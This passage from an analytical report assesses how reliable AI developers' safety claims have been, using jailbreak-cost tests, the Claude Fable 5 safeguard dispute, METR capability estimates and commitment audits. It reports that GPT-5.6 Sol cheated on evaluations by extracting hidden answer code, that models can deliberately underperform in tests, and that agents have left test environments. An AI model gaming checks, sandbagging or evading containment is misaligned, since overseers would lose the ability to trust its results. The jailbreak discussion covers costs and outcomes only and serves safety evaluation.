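| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for one that worked in every domain, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; more than $14,000 |

The larger figure, $14,000, is about 240 times the smaller, $58, and because it is a minimum, the true gap could be much wider. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models. It argues that other developers could close the gap, since every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that some developer already defends against.

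The costs are for a low-effort attacker. FAR.AI reports that for some models, a skilled jailbreaker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. It also held back some attacks, and it says that finding no universal jailbreak doesn't certify a model as secure. If Callahan's account of AISI's results is correct, AISI's experts broke GPT-5.6 before release. FAR.AI's toolkit found nothing afterwards. Fixes made in between may explain part of the difference, and the attackers' skill probably explains some of the rest. A method that worked on 70% of requests would also fall below the three-quarters cut-off and not be counted, but it would still be useful to a criminal.

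Prices like these could give safeguard claims the common unit they lack. FAR.AI notes that companies have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. A developer could instead predict before release that nobody will find a universal jailbreak for less than $10,000 with a named version of a public toolkit. Testers could then compare the estimate with the outcome in dollars, as auditors compare a road's estimated and actual costs. Toolkits will improve, so anyone comparing prices from different years would need to re-run the old toolkit, much as Flyvbjerg adjusted road costs for inflation.

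### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

One safeguard claim led to a model's withdrawal from the whole market. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert, so the company gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. The case for releasing Fable 5 to everyone therefore depended heavily on the safeguards.

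At launch, Anthropic said that its classifiers had kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tests, though nobody in those tests had tried to evade the classifiers. It also said that outside bounty hunters had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of attacks. Outside testing organisations hadn't found one on long tasks either, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first test. According to Anthropic, one partner had sent single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 had complied with none. Anthropic said that it probably couldn't prevent universal jailbreaks altogether. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough for its staff to notice an attacker before anyone used one at scale.

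Within days, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had got past Fable 5's safeguards. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic said that separate classifiers keep running even when someone persuades the model to stop refusing, so a real jailbreak has to get past them and provide meaningful help with something dangerous.

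On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, an official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It repeated that its tests had shown the safeguards to be substantially more effective than those of any earlier model, and that "No testers have yet been able to find a universal jailbreak", though it added that someone probably would eventually. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall,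 no leading developer could release a new model.

The June order is weak evidence that the safeguards failed, because the government and Anthropic were already in conflict. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models after it refused contract terms that the Pentagon wanted. Some observers saw the order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous the underlying model was.

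The order was based on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the Amazon method had exposed none of the abilities that set the Mythos models apart.

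Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". His statement confirms the approval but not the researchers' reported view of the safeguards.

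### Did Anthropic's claim fail?

Testers have since found narrow jailbreaks but no universal one that was easy to find. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) describes tests by 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI security flaws. Eleven jailbreaks that 0DIN already knew about worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The shutdown interrupted the tests, so 11 is a minimum. These figures support the claim that Fable 5 was better protected than Anthropic's earlier models. FAR.AI's July result is consistent with the claim that universal jailbreaks are hard to find.

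The 11 jailbreaks may be compatible with the partner's finding that 30 public techniques all failed. The partner sent single messages asking for help with cyberattacks, and jailbreaks often work on some subjects but not others. Settling this would require a shared list of requests, which is another argument for a public toolkit.

Amazon's method was narrow, so its result didn't contradict the claim about universal jailbreaks. The result is harder to reconcile with the claim that the safeguards block hacking. In a later account of the classifiers, Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities it expects them to block, and Amazon obtained one working demonstration. Anthropic considers this a minor breach. It had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says that Amazon's method got into the margin without reaching the dangerous behaviour beyond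 it. The Commerce Department's letter offered no different assessment of the flaw and, by Anthropic's account, gave no specifics.

Anthropic's strongest defence is that weaker models could do the same thing, so the jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic ran that comparison itself, but it named the models, so other researchers with access to the Amazon report could repeat it. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, also thought the bypass probably wasn't a practical problem, and pointed to OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks.

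Taken literally, Anthropic's claims about Fable 5 have mostly held, but they were hard to contradict. The company said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak yet and that somebody probably would, so whether or not testers find one, the result fits part of what it said. Only the promise that universal jailbreaks would be slow and costly to find could have clearly failed, and Anthropic attached no number of hours or dollars to it. If AISI had completed its universal jailbreak in a second day of testing, Anthropic could still have argued that a day of experts' time was costly.

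The safeguards have also changed since they were tested in June and July. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced changes that cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. In September the company released Fable 5.1, which it says permits users to find software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits, so part of what alarmed the government in June is now allowed. The tests can therefore show whether the June claims were accurate, but they are weaker evidence about today's product.

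### A severity scale drafted after the dispute

Anthropic's reply to the order was partly that the industry had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. It has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores:

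- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- On how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the method into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker get hold of the method?

If a jailbreak adds nothing to what available tools can do, it scores zero on the first question, the scoring stops, and it receives a 0 overall. On Anthropic's evidence, weaker models could match everything Amazon's method produced, so that method scores 0. Assessors may never lower a score, but they may raise one when they think the formula understates the danger, for example if a jailbreak reveals a serious unknown flaw in widely used software.

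Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell just before then would have scored high, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

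The scale is less suitable for judging whether a developer's claim was true. A public method that defeated Fable 5's safeguards on every request and took no skill to use would make Anthropic's statement that no universal jailbreak had been found out of date, but it would score 0 if other available models were just as capable. Scores would also fall as ordinary tools caught up with the jailbroken model, even if safeguards didn't improve. A developer could lower the scores of future jailbreaks of its models by releasing other capable models with weak safeguards. Five of the eight models that Anthropic named as able to write Amazon's demonstration were its own. The other three came from OpenAI and the makers of Kimi, so Anthropic's conclusion in this case didn't depend on its own products.

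A record of claims needs two entries for each jailbreak, one for whether it contradicted what the developer said and one for how much danger it added. People who don't work for the developer should score the danger. Anthropic drafted the scale for scoring danger after a dispute over a jailbreak, and the scale would settle that dispute in Anthropic's favour. Amazon, which had reported the jailbreak, is helping to draft the scale.

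### How many claims came before a test

Very few safeguard claims have the order that a correction needs, in which the developer says something specific and an outsider then tests it.

| Claim | Independent test | Did the claim come first? | Could the test have contradicted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2025: no universal jailbreak in about 3,000 hours | Public trial: one universal jailbreak | Yes | Yes, if read as a claim about the future |
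| OpenAI, GPT-5.5: its strongest safeguards to date | UK AISI: universal jailbreak in six hours | No, AISI tested an earlier configuration | No, it compares OpenAI's own models |
| Anthropic, Fable 5: no universal jailbreak so far, and any would be costly | Amazon, 0DIN and FAR.AI: narrow jailbreaks only | Yes | Yes, if "costly" had a number |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6: its most intensive safeguard testing so far | FAR.AI: none below $14,000 | Yes | No, it describes effort |

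A strict count gives two cases, the 2025 classifiers and Fable 5, both from Anthropic. With the same prior as before, the estimated failure rate is 25% if both claims held. It rises to 50% if the 2025 claim counts as a failure, and to 75% if Amazon's result counts as one too. The estimate therefore depends far more on how the wording of the claims is judged than on the data. Two claims from one company also provide less evidence than two independent ones.

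Using more requests in a test doesn't make this record larger. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack on only two models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

The table also leaves out the worst results in the evidence. FAR.AI broke the safeguards on Grok 4.5 for $58 and on Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300, but scoring xAI or Google would require a specific earlier claim from each company about how well those safeguards would hold.

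Other cases are missing because nobody has published them. UK AISI says that until its trends report it shared results mainly with governments and the companies concerned. Security researchers can now report suspected Fable 5 jailbreaks through a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne, but the reports go to Anthropic, which decides what becomes public. Claims can also change after publication. OpenAI has revised the system card for GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, several times, including once to correct health-test results from a misconfigured evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the changes, but anyone who wants to score the original claims later needs a copy of the card from the day of release. The card also includes OpenAI's claim that Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which FAR.AI could test by running its toolkit on both models.

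### Relevance to misuse

Safeguard tests are highly relevant to claims about misuse because safeguards are often part of the developer's argument. Anthropic held back its first Mythos model in April 2026 until it had protections strong enough for general release. If those protections had failed badly, its reason for releasing Fable 5 would no longer have held, which would be a flaw in the argument under the formula of Ord and colleagues.

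AISI's base rate of roughly 90% applies to arguments that depend on nobody finding a universal jailbreak, which are almost certainly flawed. Anthropic's argument for Fable 5 depends only on attackers being slow enough to catch, with the help of monitoring and a rule that Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days. Jailbreak tests rarely include that monitoring, so they overstate how often an attacker would succeed before anyone noticed. They also provide little evidence of whether the monitoring works, so a developer that relies on it should invite tests of how quickly its staff detect a known attacker.

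The right measure of effort also depends on the attacker. Seven hours of an expert's time is trivial for a government or a rich criminal group, but it is a serious obstacle to a lone amateur, who would need far longer and might not succeed. Anthropic worries about well-resourced attackers seeking help with dangerous biology, and AISI's experts are a reasonable stand-in for them.

Finally, an attacker who fails on one model can try another. FAR.AI argues that the industry's security depends on its weakest capable models. A developer whose safeguard claims always held would have shown that its model was hard to misuse, but the risk of catastrophe might hardly fall if a rival's equally capable model cost $24 to break. A good safeguard record should therefore lower a developer's estimate of its own model's contribution to risk more than it lowers anyone's estimate of the total.

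### Relevance to a model's own actions

The same tests provide much less evidence about harm from a model's own actions. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get past the safeguards to obtain something dangerous. A model that took harmful actions nobody had asked for would not need a jailbreak, and a classifier that detects dangerous requests might find none to flag. Developers rely on other protections against this kind of harm, such as training the model to behave well and monitoring it when it works alone.

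Some errors could carry over, since the same staff, testing habits and commercial pressure may influence both kinds of claim. OpenAI also says that Astra's protections cover both misuse and misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers didn't intend. If the same monitor guards against both, a test that defeats it is evidence about both.

Jailbreakers want to succeed and often want credit, so weak safeguards tend to come to light, but a model that concealed its abilities or intentions would produce a reassuring test result. UK AISI found that models can deliberately underperform in tests when told to, and that its methods for detecting this worked less well on a larger model doing a more complex task. It had found no model underperforming unprompted. A long record of accurate claims about jailbreaks should therefore get close to zero weight in judging a claim that a model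 has no harmful aims of its own. Incidents in which agents left their test environments are much closer to that danger.

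## Capability assessments made at release and later revised

Capability claims, unlike safeguard tests, bear on both misuse and harm from a model's own actions. A model that can't find software flaws can't exploit them itself or help a criminal do so. Much of a developer's safety argument may therefore depend on whether it correctly judged that a model had not reached a capability threshold.

Most changes to published capability figures don't count against a developer. Testers may measure the same model again with different tasks, or find and fix a fault in a test. Both correct a measurement, often one made by an outside group. Only a change in the developer's judgement of whether the model crosses a capability threshold corrects the developer's own risk claim. New measurements and repaired tests are still useful, because threshold judgements depend partly on the same sort of tests.

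### One model, three estimates

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-documented series of capability measurements. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Length means how long the task takes a human expert, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do many of them against the clock, gives each model several attempts at every task, and fits a curve to the results:

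chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, *h* was about 12 hours, and METR's figures imply a *β* of about 0.6, which makes the curve very flat. The model should succeed on about 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. When the curve is this flat, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded on 45% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, with the same *β*, its horizon would have been 8.6 hours.

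In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes, with an error range from under 2 hours to 21 hours. On 29 January 2026, METR (2026) released a new task suite, which had grown from 170 tasks to 228 and contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. The estimate rose to 320 minutes, and the top of the range fell to about 12 hours. METR had also changed the software that runs the tests. With the old tasks on the new software, the estimate was 270 minutes, so the new tasks account for the increase.

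METR then found a mistake in its own statistics. The fitting procedure included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat, and for strong models a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. METR corrected this on 3 March 2026, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). A 20% cut would put Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, so its corrected horizon lies between 11% below and 11% above the original figure.

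METR's January release lists seven models with an old and a new estimate side by side, all from before the March correction.

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
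| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The median change is +11%, and the median absolute change is 29%. By the method Flyvbjerg used for roads, an 80% chance of covering the revised figure would require an uplift of about 29%, the sixth of the seven changes ranked from lowest to highest. This error is small compared with how fast horizons grow. METR's January data give a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so horizons grow 29% in five to seven weeks.

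The seven changes are much weaker evidence than seven independent changes would be, because METR made them all at once by changing the task suite. Estimates fell for the two older models and rose for the five newer ones, and METR thinks the added tasks probably differ in difficulty from the old ones. If the correlation between the changes is 0.5, their effective sample size is 1.75. METR also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

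### How much depends on the analysis

METR's March post also tried other reasonable ways to analyse the same results for Opus 4.6, which was then the strongest model on the list. Most of them lowered its horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes:

- Leaving out the tasks that anyone can read online gave 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- Allowing for errors in the estimated task lengths gave about 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR considers this adjustment very uncertain.
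- Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success gave about 9 hours.

The last result seems backwards because a model with fewer failures got a lower score. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, and without them it is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The results of these alternatives mostly fall within the published error range, which often runs from half to double the estimate. In a January note published by METR (2026), a main author on the original horizon paper complained that many people overstate how precise the figures are.

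The suite no longer has enough hard tasks. No task takes longer than 30 hours, and METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its chart that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In June, METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

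| Scoring of a cheating attempt | 50% horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The largest figure is at least 24 times the smallest, and METR considers none of them robust. Counting cheating attempts as failures may understate a model's ability, because it might also have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes most of the evidence about long tasks.

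Even so, METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol met the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. The judgement may well be right, but scoring it later would test METR's reading of the trend more than its measurement of this model.

### Faults in the tests themselves

A broken test can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. For a risk claim, underestimating the model is worse, because it can lead a developer to say that the model lacks an ability it has.

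SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that companies have used for years to compare models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82) had test cases that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem could therefore have lost up to 16 points out of 100. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and reviews AI tests, has since rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

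OpenAI audited only problems that models tended to fail, so the audit couldn't fairly count both tests that reject correct solutions and tests that accept wrong ones. The second kind would mostly be among the problems that models passed.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, had faults in 42% of them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes Epoch's corrected version, which cut the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. The faults probably lowered scores more often than they raised them, because a wrong answer in the key causes every correct answer to be marked wrong, while a solver's mistake is unlikely to match the key.

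Faults in METR's task suite could make models look either weaker or stronger than they were. For the January update, METR removed 15 tasks and altered 53 others, often because a description was confusing, a scoring function had errors or a model could cheat easily. The estimated lengths of the longest tasks are probably too high, because tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to end up at the top of the list. This inflates the time horizons of the strongest models.

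| Fault | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: tests reject correct solutions | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified: models saw problems in training | Too high |
| FrontierMath: faulty problems | Probably too low |
| METR: curves fitted too flat | Too high for strong models, too low for weak ones |
| METR: lengths of the longest tasks | Probably too high for the strongest models |

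Adding the same percentage to every score would not correct these errors, because it would reduce the error on one benchmark and increase it on another. Someone would need to audit the test each developer relied on, including the answers it accepted.

### Abilities that appear after release

A model's ability also depends on the software around it, called a scaffold, which lets it run code, search files, split a job into steps and check its own work. A developer has limited time to find a good scaffold and good prompts before release, but its customers can keep improving theirs for as long as the model is available. An honest test at release can therefore underestimate what the same model can do a year later.

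UK AISI used SWE-bench to compare models in a minimal scaffold with the best agents that outsiders had built around them. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The newest model in a minimal scaffold typically did worse than the previous generation's best agent, so testing only with a minimal scaffold would have missed more than a generation of progress. The gap has narrowed since. AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now add less, whether the benchmark has become too easy, or whether outsiders haven't yet caught up with the newest models. AISI also warns that its own tests may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

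When METR changed its software in January, it ran the same tasks on five models with the old and new systems, which gives a more recent measure of how much the setup matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, and GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. The median size of the five changes was 17%. Part of that is chance, because results vary between runs, but METR found statistically significant differences for GPT-4o and o3 and concluded that its old setup had elicited slightly better performance from them.

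Outside testers have even less time than developers do. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. It adds that companies now get much of their progress from techniques applied after a model's first training, including letting it use more computing power on each answer. A customer with a larger budget than the tester may see abilities that the tester did not.

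Tests can also overstate ability, because most of them use tasks that a computer can mark. In November 2026, METR updated its measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A developer that judged research ability from coding tests alone could overstate it.

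### Threshold judgements since 2025

Until 2025 developers could usually say that their models were far below the thresholds in their safety frameworks. This changed first in biology, where several companies released models with extra safeguards that year. According to Bengio and colleagues, they did so because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic added such safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent in July. In August Google reported in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that the model had reached an early-warning level, which Google sets below the threshold.

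OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. In February 2026, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In June, Anthropic stated in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but had not crossed the threshold for new kinds of chemical or biological weapons.

| Date | Developer and model | Ability | Judgement | Since then |
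|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Biological weapons | Could not rule out, added protections | Not settled |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biological weapons | Treated as High for caution | Not settled |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Biological weapons | Early-warning level reached | Not settled |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyberattacks | Treated as High for caution | Not settled |
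| June 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos 5 | New chemical or biological weapons | Not reached | Not settled |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattacks | Could not rule out Critical | Critical, 1 September |
| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic, its models in July | Speeding up AI research | Not reached | Disputed |

Most of these judgements may never be settled. A developer that has already added protections gains little by proving that it needed them, and a test that could prove it might require a novice to attempt something too dangerous for anyone to try. Four of the seven are also cautious claims that later tests can hardly contradict.

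GPT-6 Astra is the only clear case of a precautionary warning that was later confirmed. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it announced that Astra was its first model at that level. Customers got access from 3 September. The warning was useful because OpenAI acted on it 25 days before it confirmed the model's level, and before the model was on sale. This case does not show that such warnings usually come true. OpenAI had to settle this one quickly because it was about to release the model, while the older precautions have had no such deadline.

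### Anthropic and the speed of AI research

In August 2026, Anthropic judged whether AI was dramatically speeding up the company's own research. Of the available cases, this comes closest to a developer concluding that a threshold had not been reached and later evidence contradicting it. Developers set thresholds for this kind of speedup because models that help build their successors could make dangerous abilities appear faster than anyone can prepare for them.

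*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. Anthropic reaches it when it observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). It was less sure than before, partly because its models did so well on its best tests that the tests could no longer distinguish them (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

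METR studied Anthropic's data for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

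A rate of 1.9 is just below 2, so whether Anthropic was wrong depends on details of the definition. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote for herself and had not seen the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The words "or expects" support her view, because a company whose speed-up is 1.9 and rising should expect to reach 2 soon. The answer also depends on the baseline. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already helping a good deal by then, the speed-up over unaided research is greater than 1.9, but if progress had been faster in an earlier period, the speed-up over that period would be smaller.

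Anthropic has not withdrawn its August judgement, but it has moved closer to METR's. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in its November filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

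The August claim may have been an honest underestimate. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected much acceleration either. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The estimate also grew as data arrived, from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card in September to about 1.7 in a later card, and then to 1.9 when METR included models that Anthropic had not released. People outside the company couldn't have calculated the last figure, because they had no scores for those models.

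Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions by arguing that the details would help others go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave METR as the only outside judge. METR's earlier check of Opus 5.5 looked at the same acceleration but did not try to verify any of Anthropic's thresholds.

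In a count of failed claims, this case is one "not reached" claim that an outsider examined closely. With the same prior as for the safeguard claims, the estimated failure rate is 67% if the claim failed and 33% if it held, and a single case can't narrow the estimate further.

### Relevance to catastrophic risk

Capability measurements are the largest record available for AI. METR's first suite covered 33 models, while only two safeguard claims were made before a test that could have contradicted them. But METR made those measurements, so their errors show how accurately anyone can measure a model rather than how candid a developer is. A reader can use these errors to widen the error range around a developer's test results. Only the record of threshold judgements could correct a developer, and it holds seven cases, of which one is confirmed and one is disputed.

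Some cases never enter either record. METR publishes a time horizon only when it has an estimate it considers reliable, and in September its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without one. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but a future tester might have to change some.

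Capability is also only one part of risk. A model that can help with an attack does harm only if someone wants to attack and safeguards fail, and a model that can speed up research does harm only if the result is dangerous and nobody stops it. METR's review of Anthropic, for example, found that the threshold had plausibly been crossed but that the risk was low. In the formula of Ord and colleagues, a mistaken finding of "not reached" is a flaw in the argument, but the risk given that flaw depends on what else the developer had in place. If the developer argued only that the model lacked the ability, nothing else supports its claim of safety. The record should therefore count heavily against claims of inability, and much less against claims that rest on monitoring or filters.

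When a developer is late to recognise that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the error can be measured as the number of months the model had the ability without the protections the framework requires. If Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the delay was already almost four months when METR reported on 5 November. A regulator with enough such delays could rank them, as Flyvbjerg ranked overruns, and use the ranking to set how many months of expected progress each developer must prepare for. At METR's faster estimate of the trend, a four-month delay would mean planning for a time horizon about two and a half times the one just measured.

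## Audits of whether developers kept their safety commitments

Recognising in time that a model has crossed a threshold helps only if the developer then adds the protections it promised. Outsiders can often check whether a company kept a promise more easily than whether it judged a risk correctly, and several groups have tried to score companies on their promises. These audits cover many more companies than the records of jailbreaks and threshold judgements do. But auditors mostly see what companies choose to publish, so their scores are limited evidence of what companies actually did.

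### Sixteen companies and 30 indicators

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to report publicly on what the models can and can't do. They also agreed to protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

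In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the text of the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently assigned all 480 scores, using only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363, or 76%. Two people answering by coin toss would agree on about 50%, so the indicators left a good deal to judgement. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion.

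Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more.

| Commitment | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
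| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues report 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, which has no points for weight security in the text but all three in the detailed table. Companies earned 8 of the 48 available points (17%) without Palantir's three, or 11 (22.9%) with them.

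### Zeros that may not be broken promises

A zero means the researchers found no public document showing that the company had done what it promised. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could protect its weights perfectly, disclose nothing about it and score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that publishing everything about security could weaken it. They also point out that at least one company met each weight-security indicator, so others could probably disclose more without harm.

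The scores therefore mix two quantities:

share of "yes" scores = share of promises kept × share of kept promises that leave public evidence

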